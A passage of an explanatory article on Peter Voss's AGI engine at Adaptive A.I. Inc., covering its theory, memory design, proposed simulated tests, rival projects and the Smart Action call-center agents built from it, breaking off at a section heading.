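# Peter Voss's AGI engine at Adaptive A.I. Inc. (a2i2) and the systems that came from it

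## What Adaptive A.I. set out to build, and why

The software entrepreneur Peter Voss founded the research company Adaptive A.I. Inc. (a2i2) in 2001 to build one program that could learn many kinds of task, which the company called its AGI engine. Voss began as an electronics engineer and then built a business-software company in South Africa, which he listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, according to Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*. He sold his stake in the early 1990s and then studied intelligence for five years, according to what he told the podcast InTechnology, or ten, according to Emerj. He told the podcast that he was proud of the South African company's software, but that it had no common sense and could not reason or learn.

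Voss announced the company to friends and fellow futurists on 10 December 2001, in a message titled with its provisional name, *Adaptive Intelligence Inc* (Voss, 2001). He wrote that it would develop and commercialize a "general intelligence software engine", probably the first. He was looking for investors and for programmers, who needed no experience in AI because the project covered "totally new territory".

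Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can learn and do a wide range of tasks that nobody built it for. Narrow AI handles one task or domain. When a2i2 began, nearly all AI was narrow. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, list chess, medical diagnosis and theorem proving among narrow AI's specialties. Voss's favourite example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s but could not have played checkers. In his view, the intelligence belonged to the engineers who worked out how a computer could play chess. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, call this "external" intelligence and contrast it with the internal kind, where the system itself works out what to do.

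To get the internal kind, Voss turned to a cognitive architecture, a design that specifies how memory, perception, learning, reasoning and action fit together in one system.

### Intelligence as the ability to learn

The theory behind the engine is in a single long paper, *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. A more intelligent system can cope with more complex and more novel situations. General intelligence is then the set of "domain-independent skills necessary for acquiring a wide range of domain-specific knowledge". It depends mainly on how well a system can acquire and apply knowledge, and little on how much it already has, so an encyclopedia scores nothing by this standard while a small child does well.

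Voss requires the learning to be autonomous, goal-directed and adaptive. One of the tasks he planned for the engine, watching the video monitors of a factory or office for trouble, can illustrate all three conditions:

- **Autonomous.** The system learns from exposure to its surroundings and from its own exploration. The monitor would learn what the building normally looks like just by scanning it.
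- **Goal-directed.** The system learns selectively, taking from a flood of data what its current goal requires. The monitor would scan coarsely most of the time, and learn to look more closely when it had to tell a minor disturbance from a serious one.
- **Adaptive.** New knowledge joins up with old knowledge and changes as circumstances do. If the owners rearranged the building, or moved the monitor to a different one, further exposure would be enough and nobody would have to reprogram it.

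Generality in this sense is a matter of degree. Voss's scale runs from responses fixed by genes at the bottom to human beings at the top, with dogs somewhere in the middle. He admits that generality can weaken performance at a particular task. All else being equal, he says, Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if IBM had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose disease.

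The definition makes progress hard to measure. A score on a single task or a knowledge test is a poor measure of the ability to acquire new skills or knowledge. In 2002 there were also no agreed tests of low-level general intelligence, and Voss expected to develop his own during the project.

### A few abilities, working together

Voss argues that such a learner needs surprisingly few abilities. It must remember and recognize patterns, relate them to one another, learn and perform actions, use feedback from a system of goals, and adjust its own settings. A pattern is a stored set of feature values, fixed or changing over time, such as the colour and shape of a ball or the way it bounces. None of these abilities is a breakthrough by itself, but intelligence is supposed to come from integrating them so tightly that each supports the rest.

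Voss thinks the foundation needs nothing more, because abstract thought, language and logic are all elaborations of the same pattern processing. He calls this view controversial but gives two reasons for it. First, work in cognitive psychology, particularly Howard Margolis's book *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition*, treats pattern processing as the mechanism beneath all higher thought. Second, the gap between humans and other higher animals looks small, whether judged by genetics, the short time evolution took to cross it, or the way children develop. If so, reproducing the intelligence of a higher animal would be most of the work of reproducing a human's.

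This is weak support for a large claim. A short step for evolution might still be a long one for an engineer, since a few genetic changes can alter a brain in ways nobody yet knows how to copy. Voss says in the 2002 paper that he will elaborate, but he mostly lists ten future developments. One is deduction through "selective concept activation", and two others are learning language and learning logic. He kept some algorithms back as trade secrets, so he may have had a fuller answer than he published.

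If he was right, though, programmers would have far less work, because they would solve the problem of learning once instead of solving each domain separately, and the system would learn the rest. Voss calls such a system a "Seed AI". It starts with a few well-chosen abilities and builds on them. In a later phase it would understand its own design well enough to improve it.

### What follows for the design

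Voss draws a dozen design choices from this theory, and most of them set a2i2 against the common practice of the time.

The engine was meant to learn its knowledge rather than have people enter it, as other projects did. The leading example was Doug Lenat's Cyc, which had employed people since the mid-1980s to type in common-sense facts in formal logic. Voss doubted that any number of facts would enable a program to discover new ones, and the facts would need constant maintenance. So a2i2's engine was to have no conventional database of knowledge and no programs for learned skills. A single network would hold both the knowledge and the skills, and would reorganize itself as it learned.

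Voss also wanted the engine to learn in real time, adding or changing knowledge one experience at a time while in use. Many AI systems learned in batches instead. Their makers gathered data, trained the system on it, and had to retrain or reprogram it when conditions changed. Real-time learning requires the system to act as well as perceive, and to choose where to direct its senses and in how much detail. Voss points out that when people select and tidy data beforehand, the intelligence used to select it is theirs rather than the system's.

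Voss considers concepts probably the most important part of the design. A concept in his sense is a group of related patterns whose boundaries shift with context. For example, what counts as "large" differs for a mouse and a house. He objects to concepts that programmers define by hand as symbols, because such symbols lack grounding, the connection to what the system senses that gives an internal representation its meaning. He asks whether the facts about cats and dogs in a program's database really mean anything to it if it has never seen or dealt with an animal. The concern comes from philosophy as much as from engineering, and he cites Ayn Rand's *Introduction to Objectivist Epistemology* as one of his influences. In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) still put concepts at the centre of the theory and rank acquiring knowledge above having it.

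Voss argues against evolving such a system, which would mean generating many variant programs and keeping those that score best. He says nobody knows of a single scale on which to score general intelligence, so the process would have no direction. Evolution also takes a great many trials and produces designs that people struggle to understand or repair. He also argues against copying the brain, by analogy with aviation, where engineers found it easier to build planes than to reverse-engineer birds. A brain has machinery for growth, reproduction and self-repair that software does not need, and an engineered system could have features no brain has, such as exact recall and a record of its own reasoning that it could retrace.

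The comparison with aviation is weaker than it sounds. Aircraft builders had worked out a good deal about lift and thrust, whereas Voss says his team was willing to implement "poorly understood algorithms" and see what happened. That is a reasonable way to do research, but it means the case for engineering intelligence rather than copying it depends on his theory of intelligence being right.

The last choice was to begin with animal-level intelligence. Voss argues that the hard part of AGI is the robust conceptual learning of a higher primate or a young child, and that robotics, language and formal logic are a "costly sideshow" until that works. The prototypes would therefore run in simple simulated worlds, with crude senses and little ability to move. Voss cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, as evidence that a mind can do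 without much sensory input or movement. But both had human brains, and Keller had a sense of touch. In his 2024 interview with InTechnology, Voss accepted that some form of vision or touch is probably necessary for grasping a three-dimensional world.

He warned in the same 2002 paper that commercial considerations sometimes divert projects like his. The first product a2i2 made from its engine would hold conversations over the telephone, an application far removed from animal-level cognition.

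### Is there any such thing as general intelligence?

All of this assumes that general intelligence exists. Many researchers disagreed. Voss guessed that 80% of people in AI believed instead in a large collection of specific skills and knowledge, an estimate he called a caricature with more than a grain of truth. If they were right, a2i2 would have no small core to build, and each new domain would need its own machinery.

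Serious arguments support their view. The psychologist Howard Gardner divides human intelligence into largely separate kinds, such as linguistic, musical, spatial and interpersonal. Pennachin and Goertzel, who were trying to build AGI, concede that "human intelligence is not all that general". Much of it serves situations that recurred in our evolution, such as seeing, moving and dealing with other people. They note that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do much better when the same problem is framed as a familiar social situation. In robotics, researchers such as Rodney Brooks built agents for particular environments. According to Voss, this school believes that intelligence always belongs to some ecological niche.

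Voss answers the roboticists in a part of the paper that he wrote with Shane Legg, another AI researcher. They say that humans deal effectively with a wide range of problems far outside anything one could call our niche. That is true, and it refutes the claim that intelligence can never leave its niche, but it does not show that a small core of abilities lets us do so. People might get their breadth from many specialized mechanisms together with tools that took centuries to invent. Pennachin and Goertzel describe something close to this when they say that outside the domains evolution equipped us for, we fall back on slow methods like mathematics and computer programming. They expect any AGI with similarly limited resources to have specializations too.

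Some of the dispute is about the word "general". Wang (2007) writes in his online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, that one standard objection to AGI is that general intelligence does not exist. He points out that no AGI researcher has proposed a system that can solve every problem. In 2007, he and Goertzel described the goal as a system with the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience. Such a system could still be much better at some things than at others.

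The 2002 paper does not try to answer the empirical question of how much built-in specialization broad learning requires. Voss says there that he takes the existence of domain-independent abilities as given. He built the engine to find out how much specialization was needed. He acknowledged that programs had already done all of its planned test tasks many times, but the engine was meant to do them with no task-specific programming, which would be new.

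### Who named AGI

Voss wrote the paper for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. When the paper appeared online in August 2002, the book was still titled *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, so the phrase was already in the subtitle. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought "Real AI" too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives, and that Legg came up with "artificial general intelligence". Voss remembers a joint decision by Goertzel, Legg and himself. Goertzel's account of who proposed the words is probably more reliable, since he claims no credit for them. The book came out as *Artificial General Intelligence*, with a 2007 copyright date.

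Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, had used the term before any of the three, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about future arms races. He defined it as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. This definition is much more demanding than Voss's, under which a dog has some general intelligence. Goertzel learned of the paper only some years after the book, so the editors' circle seems to have come up with the name independently and then made it popular.

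### The companies

Voss carried the work through four companies, and the published accounts disagree about several of the dates.

- **Adaptive A.I. Inc. (a2i2), 2001.** Voss's own announcement settles the year, and Podbean's *About Peter Voss* also has December 2001. Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss* has him running the company from 2002 to 2017.
- **Smart Action, 2008.** This company sold automated telephone agents. Singularity Weblog and Lifeboat Foundation both date it to 2008, CXOTalk's *Peter Voss, Aigo.ai* to 2009.
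- **AGI Innovations (AGi3), 2013 or 2014.** Voss formed it to resume the research. Lifeboat Foundation gives 2013, and Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* gives early 2014.
- **Aigo, 2017.** The year is Lifeboat Foundation's. Voss and Jovanović use the name for the whole project since a2i2, which is how they can speak of 20 years of Aigo prototypes.

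## The AGI engine: how it stored, learned and was tested

a2i2's engine had three parts: a cognitive core, control and interface logic, and a set of probes. The core was the memory, the single network of nodes and links that held both knowledge and skills. The control logic ran the network's cycle, adjusted its settings and carried data in and out. The probes were pluggable sensors and actuators, real or simulated.

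This example combines parts of the engine that Voss describes separately. Suppose a visual probe faces a cup in a simulated room. Code in the probe, called a feature extractor, turns the image into a list of numbers for properties like colour, size and shape. The control logic passes this list, called a feature vector, to the core, which compares it with its stored patterns. If one matches, the engine has recognized something, and links from that pattern may call up a name or trigger an action through another probe. If nothing matches, the core stores the list as a new pattern. The engine can also direct the visual probe to look elsewhere, or in finer detail.

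Voss says the main innovation was selecting and integrating established techniques. Since a2i2 kept its own algorithms secret, nobody could rebuild the engine from his paper. The best guide to the missing parts is the published work he drew on, especially lazy learning and Growing Neural Gas.

### The published methods behind the memory

A lazy learner stores its examples and doesn't process them further until it receives a query. Dietterich, Wettschereck and colleagues add that such methods are usually "local", meaning they answer using only the stored examples closest to the query. To identify an unfamiliar fruit, a lazy program would find the most similar fruits in its memory and give their name. The collection Voss cites, Aha's *Lazy Learning* (1997), covers algorithms of this kind, which typically also discard each answer after giving it. Learning is instant because it consists of saving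 an example, but memory keeps filling up and searches take longer as it does.

Growing Neural Gas is a way of mapping data whose layout nobody knows in advance. Fritzke (1995), in *A Growing Neural Gas Network Learns Topologies*, describes a network of units, each with a position in the space of possible inputs. If the inputs have two features, this space is like a sheet of graph paper and each input is a point on it. The network starts with two units in random positions and repeats these steps for every input:

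1. Find the unit nearest to the input, and the second nearest.
2. Increase the age of every link attached to the nearest unit.
3. Add the squared distance between the input and the nearest unit to that unit's running error.
4. Move the nearest unit a fraction of the way towards the input, and its linked neighbours a much smaller fraction. Fritzke's simulation used 0.2 and 0.006.
5. Link the nearest and second-nearest units. If they already have a link, reset its age to zero.
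6. Delete links above a maximum age, which was 50 in the simulation, and any unit that has no links left.
7. After every 100 inputs, find the unit with the largest error, and the neighbour of that unit with the largest error. Put a new unit halfway between them, connected to both in place of their old link. Halve the errors of the two old units, and give the new unit the same error as the first.
8. Multiply every unit's error by 0.995, so that old errors gradually count for less.

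The network therefore grows where it fits the data worst. In one of Fritzke's simulations, it began with two units and, over the course of 20,000 inputs, traced a shape that was a line in some places and a surface or a solid in others. The older "neural gas" method, by Martinetz and Schulten, required the user to fix the number of units beforehand, and its settings shrank on a schedule. Fritzke's settings stay constant, so his network can keep learning indefinitely. This suited Voss's engine, which was supposed to learn for as long as it ran, and Voss credits Fritzke's design with inspiring the core's self-organizing structure.

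A lazy learner, though, stores each new example as soon as it arrives, while Growing Neural Gas stores only positions, which shift with each input, and adds units at intervals. Voss does not explain how he combined the two methods. His description suggests that the engine stored new patterns at once, like a lazy learner, and then kept the collection compact by merging and reorganizing them.

### Two cups and a carton

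An example with invented numbers shows how this might have worked. Suppose the visual probe rates objects from 0 to 1 on two features, roundness and height, though a real pattern would have had many more. The engine has stored a cup at (0.80, 0.30), with a tolerance of 0.10 on each feature.

A second cup measures (0.84, 0.28). It differs from the first by 0.04 in roundness and 0.02 in height, which is within tolerance, so the engine merges it with the stored pattern instead of keeping a near-duplicate. Voss calls this "nudging" and says it also accumulates some statistics. He gives no formula, but if nudging worked like Fritzke's fourth step, with the same fraction of 0.2, the stored cup would move to (0.808, 0.296).

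The next input is a milk carton at (0.40, 0.70). It differs from the cup by about 0.4 on both features, which is far outside the tolerance, so the engine creates a new node for it.

The engine learned the carton from one look and did not have to relearn cups, which is what Voss meant by real-time learning. Most neural network research at the time used back-propagation, which adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors on examples with known answers. Voss considered this method powerful but poorly suited to learning a little at a time.

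The classifications depend heavily on the tolerance. At 0.03, the second cup would have counted as a separate kind of object, and at 0.45 the carton would have counted as a cup. Voss says that the engine adjusted its tolerances as it learned, but he doesn't explain how. This is a serious omission, because knowing which differences matter is a large part of having a concept.

When an input resembled several stored patterns, the engine could return only the closest match, which is called winner-take-all matching, or a group of similar patterns. Voss also lists "forced choice", which presumably meant picking the best candidate even when none fitted well. The engine could complete a pattern from part of it, such as the visible half of a cup behind the carton. It could also search by any feature, so the same memory could sort objects by roundness for one purpose and by height for another.

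Merging alone would not keep the memory small, so the engine also deleted patterns that turned out to be unimportant "as judged by various criteria", which Voss does not specify.

### Links, actions and self-monitoring

A cup represented only as a point among other points has little meaning, so the engine gave its patterns context by linking them. It linked patterns that occurred together or in sequence, lay close together in space, or came through the same sense. For example, if a trainer said "cup" while the cup was in view, the engine could link the sound to the sight.

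Hearing the word later would send activation along the link and prime the cup's node, so that a blurred shape that might be a cup or a bowl would be more likely to match the cup. Activation faded at a rate the engine could adjust, and whatever was still active formed its short-term memory. When activation was strong and there was little sensory input, the engine could "recognize" a stored pattern spontaneously, much as a person might think of a cup without seeing one.

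The engine stored actions as patterns too. Developers could supply an action in a configuration script, a trainer could teach it, or the engine could discover it by trying things at random. A link between a stimulus and a response could either trigger the response or inhibit it. Reinforcement learning continually strengthened or weakened these links according to the results of the engine's actions. For example, if approaching red objects led to a penalty, the link from red objects to approaching would weaken.

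One probe, the "system probe", monitored the engine's own state and controlled settings such as the noise tolerance, the learning rate and how much to explore. In the 2007 version of his paper, Voss compares this self-monitoring to the cognitive side of emotions like curiosity, boredom and disappointment. An engine that had stopped learning in one room might register something like boredom and move to another. He does not explain how the engine computed such states, or say whether they improved its learning.

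### From patterns to concepts

These mechanisms plausibly explain how a machine could learn to recognize cups, but they explain much less well how it could form the concept of a container. The cup and the carton both hold liquid, but they are far apart in the example, and a tolerance wide enough to cover both would also cover many other things. The engine would have to notice what people do with them and group them by that use. Voss mentions additional mechanisms for grouping patterns by association or function, but only in a single sentence.

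Things that change over time are another difficulty. The engine was supposed to store a movement as readily as a colour, and Voss says most AI designs avoided this because it is technically hard. But he does not say how the engine would recognise that a fast bounce and a slow bounce of the same ball are alike.

Voss calls forming concepts without human help a key test of intelligence, and says that systems with hand-defined concepts fail it. Yet his list of future work includes "abstract and merged concept formation", along with deduction and language. The 2007 version has the same list, although by then the project had reached the last of its five planned stages, "increased level of functionality". The engine may well have formed simple concepts, in the sense of clusters of similar patterns, but a2i2 published no evidence for Voss's larger claim that the same machinery would extend to abstract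 thought.

### Three tests in simulated worlds

Voss proposed three initial tests, all in two-dimensional simulated worlds. In the first, an adaptive security monitor, the engine watches a factory or office and reports one of three states: green for normal, yellow for a minor or familiar disturbance, and red for everything else. A trainer teaches the yellow disturbances with samples. This is a good test because nobody can show the engine every possible emergency, so it has to detect when something lies outside what it has learned.

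The sight assistant controls a movable eye. A trainer teaches it spoken commands for moving the eye around several rooms, and names for what it sees there. It then has to identify at least a hundred objects aloud. The objects vary in colour, size, shape, movement and background, and the trainer can add new ones at any time.

In the maze explorer, the engine steers a simulated creature through a world of fixed and moving objects. The engine has to discover which kinds of object are good for the creature and which are bad, then find its way around obstacles and bad objects to reach good ones that are out of sight. A trainer can also teach it tricks, as one might teach a dog.

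If one engine learned all three tasks without being tailored to each, that would be good evidence for Voss's approach. Voss says nobody would tailor it, but this would be hard for an outsider to check, because the probes had programmable feature extractors and the configuration scripts could supply ready-made actions. A developer who chooses features that neatly separate the objects has already done part of the engine's work. Voss makes the same objection to AI systems that learn from data people have selected and tidied.

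He published no scores for any of the tests, and his only performance figures are for speed. In 2002 he wrote that the engine, before any tuning for performance, could process several complex patterns a second with "well over a million stored features" on an ordinary PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory. The 2007 version of the text changes this to "hundreds of thousands" on the same PC, without explanation. These figures count features, not patterns. If each pattern hypothetically had 100 features, a million features would amount to 10,000 patterns. The speeds are respectable for cheap hardware, but they don't show how often the engine was right.

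In December 2002, *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss, 2002) advertised for one or two people in Los Angeles to design, run and analyse training and testing tasks, mostly in return for shares. The 2007 version reports that tests of the whole system had begun, with scripts running the engine through virtual worlds and people experimenting by hand. In both versions, Voss estimates that the work "barely approaches higher-level animal cognition". He thought it exceeded animals in some respects but fell far short in others, such as sensory-motor skills.

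The company had moved on to full-scale development by April 2005, according to *Job* (Dienes, 2005), a notice for a chief technical officer to manage as many as 20 to 30 engineers and scientists. According to Futurism, the first-generation engine was completed in 2008. None of these accounts includes a test result.

### Cyc, Novamente and Cog

Without results, Voss based his case for the engine partly on the weaknesses of its rivals, in a comparison he wrote with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. The 2007 version describes Legg as "then at Adaptive A.I., Inc". Stackforce's *Shane Legg*, which appears to reproduce his career listing, lists him as a senior software engineer there from January to October 2002, under the company's provisional name. It gives his location as Wellington, New Zealand, so he probably worked remotely. This fits the biography in Oxford Martin School's *What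 can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, which says he worked mostly for American AI companies before returning to academia in 2003.

Legg was therefore an employee and not an independent judge of the engine, but he knew one of its competitors well. According to Stackforce, he had worked until May 2001 at Webmind, which developed the predecessor of Novamente, Ben Goertzel's AGI project.

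Voss and Legg doubted that Cyc's hand-entered facts would ever let it learn by itself. They also said that after many years and millions of dollars it still had a long way to go, an uncontroversial view among AGI researchers. Pennachin and Goertzel also think that Cyc "just scratches the surface" of the knowledge a mind needs, but that its database might be useful to a mature AGI.

Cog was a human-like robot at MIT, with a torso, head, eyes, arms and hands. Voss and Legg considered it the closest project to theirs among those that studied intelligence through a body's interaction with its surroundings. They admired its ambition but objected that it was confined to elementary social and physical interaction. That may describe Cog fairly, but it compares what Cog's team was building with what Voss and Legg hoped to achieve.

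Voss and Legg took Novamente more seriously because it also aimed at general intelligence. Like a2i2's engine, Novamente used spreading activation, but it added explicit logical statements about cause, time and space. Voss and Legg objected to the logic, arguing that Novamente's programmers had built in meanings by hand, so its symbols might lack grounding and the system might break down in situations its designers had not foreseen. They claimed that a2i2's engine avoided both problems because all its knowledge came from interaction with an environment.

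Pennachin and Goertzel, who were building Novamente, in effect reply to Voss in their introduction to the 2007 book. A system can use logic and still form its logical statements from experience, and they say they gave this a lot of attention when designing Novamente. They suggest that where the knowledge comes from may matter more than whether a system uses logic. Voss could hardly disagree, and the point weakens his objection considerably. His own engine also had some built-in meaning, in its scripted actions and programmed feature extractors. But Novamente was only about a quarter built, so Pennachin and Goertzel could not yet show that experience would give its symbols the meaning they needed.

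### What Pennachin and Goertzel made of it

The same introduction contains what seems to be the only outside assessment of the engine published in these years. Pennachin and Goertzel place it "loosely" among neural-network approaches, because it imitated what biological networks do at a fairly high level without modelling them closely. They trace its algorithms to neural gas but call the details original. They consider the engine unique in having a "holistic architecture focused squarely on AGI".

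They also group Voss with researchers who think logic is irrelevant to building a mind and merely describes the results of other processes. This is slightly unfair, because although he thought logic needed no machinery of its own, he intended the engine to learn it eventually.

Pennachin and Goertzel describe Voss's plan more vividly than he does. In their account, the team would build a series of increasingly complex "virtual primates", roughly following the stages of child development and evolution, until one reached human level. The first would see and hear a representation of a computer's Windows environment, rather than having an ape's senses, and would perform simple actions there. Voss does not mention this in his paper, so Pennachin and Goertzel evidently knew something about the project from elsewhere. They do not say that they saw the engine run.

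Pennachin and Goertzel judge all the projects in the book together: "None of these approaches has been terribly successful yet, in AGI terms". Several had shown practical value in specialized domains, but most were at an early stage of engineering and some were only designs. The approaches contradicted one another so much that many of the contributors had to be wrong about something important. They were competitors of Voss's and thought Novamente had an excellent chance of succeeding, but their verdict applied to Novamente too, so rivalry does not explain it. Apart from Voss and Legg, nobody who had seen the engine at work seems to have published a description of it.

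## Smart Action: telephone agents made from the engine

The first product that a2i2 sold began as a prototype personal assistant. In April 2010, Voss told Aaron Saenz of the technology site Singularity Hub that the company had turned it into a telephone agent for call centers by removing about two thirds of its capabilities. The figure is rough because capabilities have no natural unit, but Smart Action, the subsidiary that sold the agents, was offering a deliberately cut-down version of the engine. Its sales are therefore weak evidence about the parts that a2i2 left out.

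Call centers were a sensible first market. Many companies already answered their phones with interactive voice response (IVR), the automated menus that ask callers to press a key or say a word, and callers disliked them. Voss described his pitch to Emerj as "we'll have you hate it less". A call about an appointment or a delivery mostly stays on one subject, and the software could pass any call it couldn't handle to a person, so its mistakes did fairly little harm. The business started in a "small apartment near Los Angeles", according to Dallas Innovates' *Fort Worth’s SmartAction, Provider of AI‑Powered Virtual Agents to Contact Centers*.

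### What the agents could do

Another company supplied the speech recognition and telephony. Smart Action's own software, which it called a virtual agent, had to work out what the caller meant and what to do next.

Ordinary telephone systems matched speech against a list of expected words and phrases, which made recognition faster, according to an industry analyst writing for SmartData Collective. When a caller strayed from the list, the system might recognize the words but miss their meaning. The analyst once spent almost 90 minutes buying an airline ticket through one of these systems.

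Smart Action's agents could keep several interpretations of a remark open. If a caller on a bad line asks a garage for an appointment, for example, the day might sound like either "today" or "Tuesday". A simple system would pick the more likely word. An agent that keeps both possibilities open can check the calendar, find that the garage is full today, and offer a time on Tuesday.

The agents also had a memory, both within a call and between calls. According to io9's *I’m Sorry, I Can’t Connect Your Call, Dave*, which draws on a report in New Scientist, Voss said at the launch that they could follow a conversation well enough to work out whom a caller meant by "she". If a call dropped, the agent would call back and return to its previous "mental state". Voss admitted that these abilities fell far short of a person's.

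*SmartAction, El Segundo, CA*, the company's entry for the Stevie business awards, gives more examples from the version launched in 2013. A caller could ask to move an appointment to "next Tuesday afternoon" and the agent would propose a date and time. It would take "That's fine" as a yes, and could act on a request to delete the first product in an order.

For a project about general intelligence, the most important claim was that the agents got their skills mostly from training, as Voss had intended for the engine. But "training" can mean anything from the software learning from its own calls to staff correcting it by hand. The 2013 entry lists "Built-In Skills and Knowledge", including a base of concepts and facts, among the product's features. That sounds closer to the hand-entered knowledge Voss had criticized in Cyc than to learning from experience, although the entry does not give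 the source of the facts.

### The school illness line

The best-documented use of the agents was a telephone line for reporting sick children. David Kirsh, a professor of cognitive science at UC San Diego, wanted to detect disease outbreaks early from the reasons parents gave for keeping children at home. According to a federal grant record on Grantome that appears to describe this project, a rise in school absences is an early but imprecise sign of an outbreak, because children also miss school for family trips and problems at home. Recording the symptoms behind each absence should give a much more specific signal.

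HealthTechZone's *CDC Grant Recipient Picks SmartAction Virtual Agents* (2010) reported in March 2010 that Kirsh had chosen Smart Action for a pilot at an elementary school in 4S Ranch, California. A call went roughly like this:

1. A parent called the school, and the agent identified the family by Caller ID.
2. The agent asked about the child's symptoms. If the parent had also called the day before, it remembered yesterday's symptoms, which made the report quicker.
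3. The parent could add anything else as a recorded message.
4. The agent put the answers in a database. The researchers received them by email, through a direct update to the university's system, or as a web page where they could click to hear the recordings.

The local broadcaster KPBS had already reported on such a hotline in *School Absence Hotline Helps Track Sick Students* (November 2009). Its questions covered temperature, rashes, sore throats and runny noses. The principal, Richard Newman, said he used to know very little about why his students were away, but could now see how many had colds or flu, how many were on vacation, and whether the sick ones were siblings or shared a class. Other principals were asking him for the same system.

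Newman gave the most useful testimony from anyone outside the company, but he may not have been talking about Smart Action's agent. KPBS does not name the company, and it broadcast the story about four months before the news that Kirsh had chosen Smart Action. Kirsh also said he had earlier had "a poor experience trying a conventional interactive voice system". If Newman was describing that earlier system, much of the benefit came from asking parents a few standard questions, which needs no AI.

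The two reports also differ on who funded Kirsh's work. HealthTechZone reported a grant from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), while KPBS reported $200,000 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The grant record, which lists $189,263 from the NIH for the 2008 fiscal year, supports KPBS. Kirsh planned to present his findings to the CDC at the end of the school year, which may explain the confusion.

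The line seems well designed as a product, but it is weak evidence of general intelligence. People had decided in advance what the agent should ask, and most of the answers were short and predictable. Remembering yesterday's symptoms is convenient for a parent, but an ordinary program can do it by looking up a phone number in a database. The agent would have been more impressive if it had noticed, say, that several children in one class had the same unusual symptom, and had started asking other parents about it. It left finding such patterns to Kirsh and the school.

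### Clients, prices and completed calls

Saenz's 2010 report has the only detailed figures from the early years. Smart Action had about 20 clients, though half of the projects for them were still in development. It charged 15 to 25% of what a human call center would cost, and it had raised about $10 million.

The business kept growing. An early customer was a logistics company, according to socalTECH's *SmartAction Signs Customer* (2009). The 2013 award entry lists the pest-control company Terminix and the jeweller Zales as customers and gives annual revenue growth of 60 to 200%. By 2018 the clients included Royal Caribbean, Office Depot and MGM Resorts, according to socalTECH's *SmartAction Finds Funding From Staley, TVC Capital* (2018). SmartAction later announced a funding round that brought its total investment to $38 million.

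These numbers show that companies wanted the product and that it was cheap. They don't measure whether an agent that had learned to take orders for one client could use any of what it had learned to book repairs for another, which is the kind of learning a2i2 set out to build.

Setup time is the closest thing to a measure of how much carried over from one application to the next. In AI Business' *How SmartAction is revolutionising Voice Self Service with IVA* (2015), Tom Lewis, by then the chief executive, says that the company could typically launch an application in four to six weeks, while many competitors needed months. He credits a "Brain" shared by all the applications, so that an improvement to it reached every client. This suggests that Smart Action reused a good deal from one client to the next. But the company had given the same four to six weeks in 2013, and if the Brain had been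 learning general skills from each job, one would expect later jobs to go faster. Some of that time probably went on connecting to the client's own systems, though, and learning would not have shortened that part.

Completion rates, the share of calls that an agent finishes without a person, would show how well the agents worked. They also determine how much a client saves. Suppose a call costs $4 when a person handles it and the agent costs 80 cents per call. If the agent completes every call, 100 calls cost $80 instead of $400, a saving of 80%. If it completes half and the client still pays for the rest, the client spends $80 on the agent and $200 on people to handle the other 50 calls, which reduces the saving to 30%.

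The 2013 entry claims that completion rates improved over time as the agents became more intelligent, but gives no figures. One customer, reviewing the product on Software Advice, hoped to automate up to 50% of its calls and expected to reach that level in 18 to 24 months. This is one satisfied customer's target, so it is weak evidence of typical performance.

The evidence on customer satisfaction is not much better. The 2013 entry claims that the automated agents get higher Net Promoter Scores than live agents, meaning that more customers would recommend the service. Two years later Lewis claimed only that the automated agents scored about the same as people in most of the company's surveys.

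An early demonstration impressed the analyst at SmartData Collective, who found recognition rates "far above" any seen before for natural speech. Smart Action then sponsored the analyst to look for research showing that speech systems with AI were better than standard ones. The resulting white paper reported savings of almost 60% in time and almost 20% in cost. It is weaker evidence than the demonstration because Smart Action had specified the conclusion before the research began.

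### "Our AGI research was essentially halted"

Saenz hoped in 2010 that the product and the research would improve each other. This was reasonable, because sales could pay for research, thousands of real conversations could give the engine experience that no simulated world offered, and a better engine would make better agents.

Voss later gave a very different account when he announced funding for his next company. He said commercial work had completely shifted the focus from general AI to solutions for particular customers. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," he said, according to Futurism.

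Voss had warned of this danger in the 2002 paper, writing, "Sometimes commercial considerations hijack a project's direction." He also warned against attempting high-level functions too early, including language, which a telephone agent requires. The paper proposed giving commercial performance its own development track, separate from the research, and having a clear path to human-level intelligence so that people would not lose sight of the goal. These safeguards were not enough once the company had customers to look after.

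Voss told Emerj that "hardcoding" human knowledge into a system always gets good results sooner and more cheaply than waiting for the system to learn. If a client wants its agent to understand delivery dates by next month, an engineer can write the rules in time. Teaching the engine to understand dates in general might take much longer and would give this client nothing extra. Each decision to hardcode makes business sense, but a company that makes enough of them ends up with a narrow product.

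This explanation is convincing, but it counts against one of Voss's original arguments. In 2002 he expected general systems to save enough programming to be cheaper to apply than narrow ones, and he thought even his early prototypes might lead to many practical applications. By the time he spoke to Emerj, he believed narrow applications are "preferable and more effective" until a system gets close to human-level intelligence. If that is right, a partly general engine has no commercial advantage for most of its development, so somebody has to fund the research without expecting better products along the way.

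Voss maintained that commercialization had at least helped to validate a2i2's approach to AGI. It does offer some support, because unlike a laboratory demonstration, software that companies pay for year after year has to cope with real callers, who mumble, change their minds and phone from noisy rooms. But the agents used a reduced version of the engine, with another company's speech recognition, on one kind of task. Voss objected that Deep Blue's intelligence was its engineers', and the same objection applies here. According to Lewis, Smart Action's staff met clients every week to discuss improvements and kept tuning each application for as long as the project lasted. The company's publications don't show how much of the agents' success came from the engine and how much from this tuning.

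Saenz was partly right about the money. Emerj reports that Voss used the success of the telephone business to fund AGI Innovations.

### After Voss

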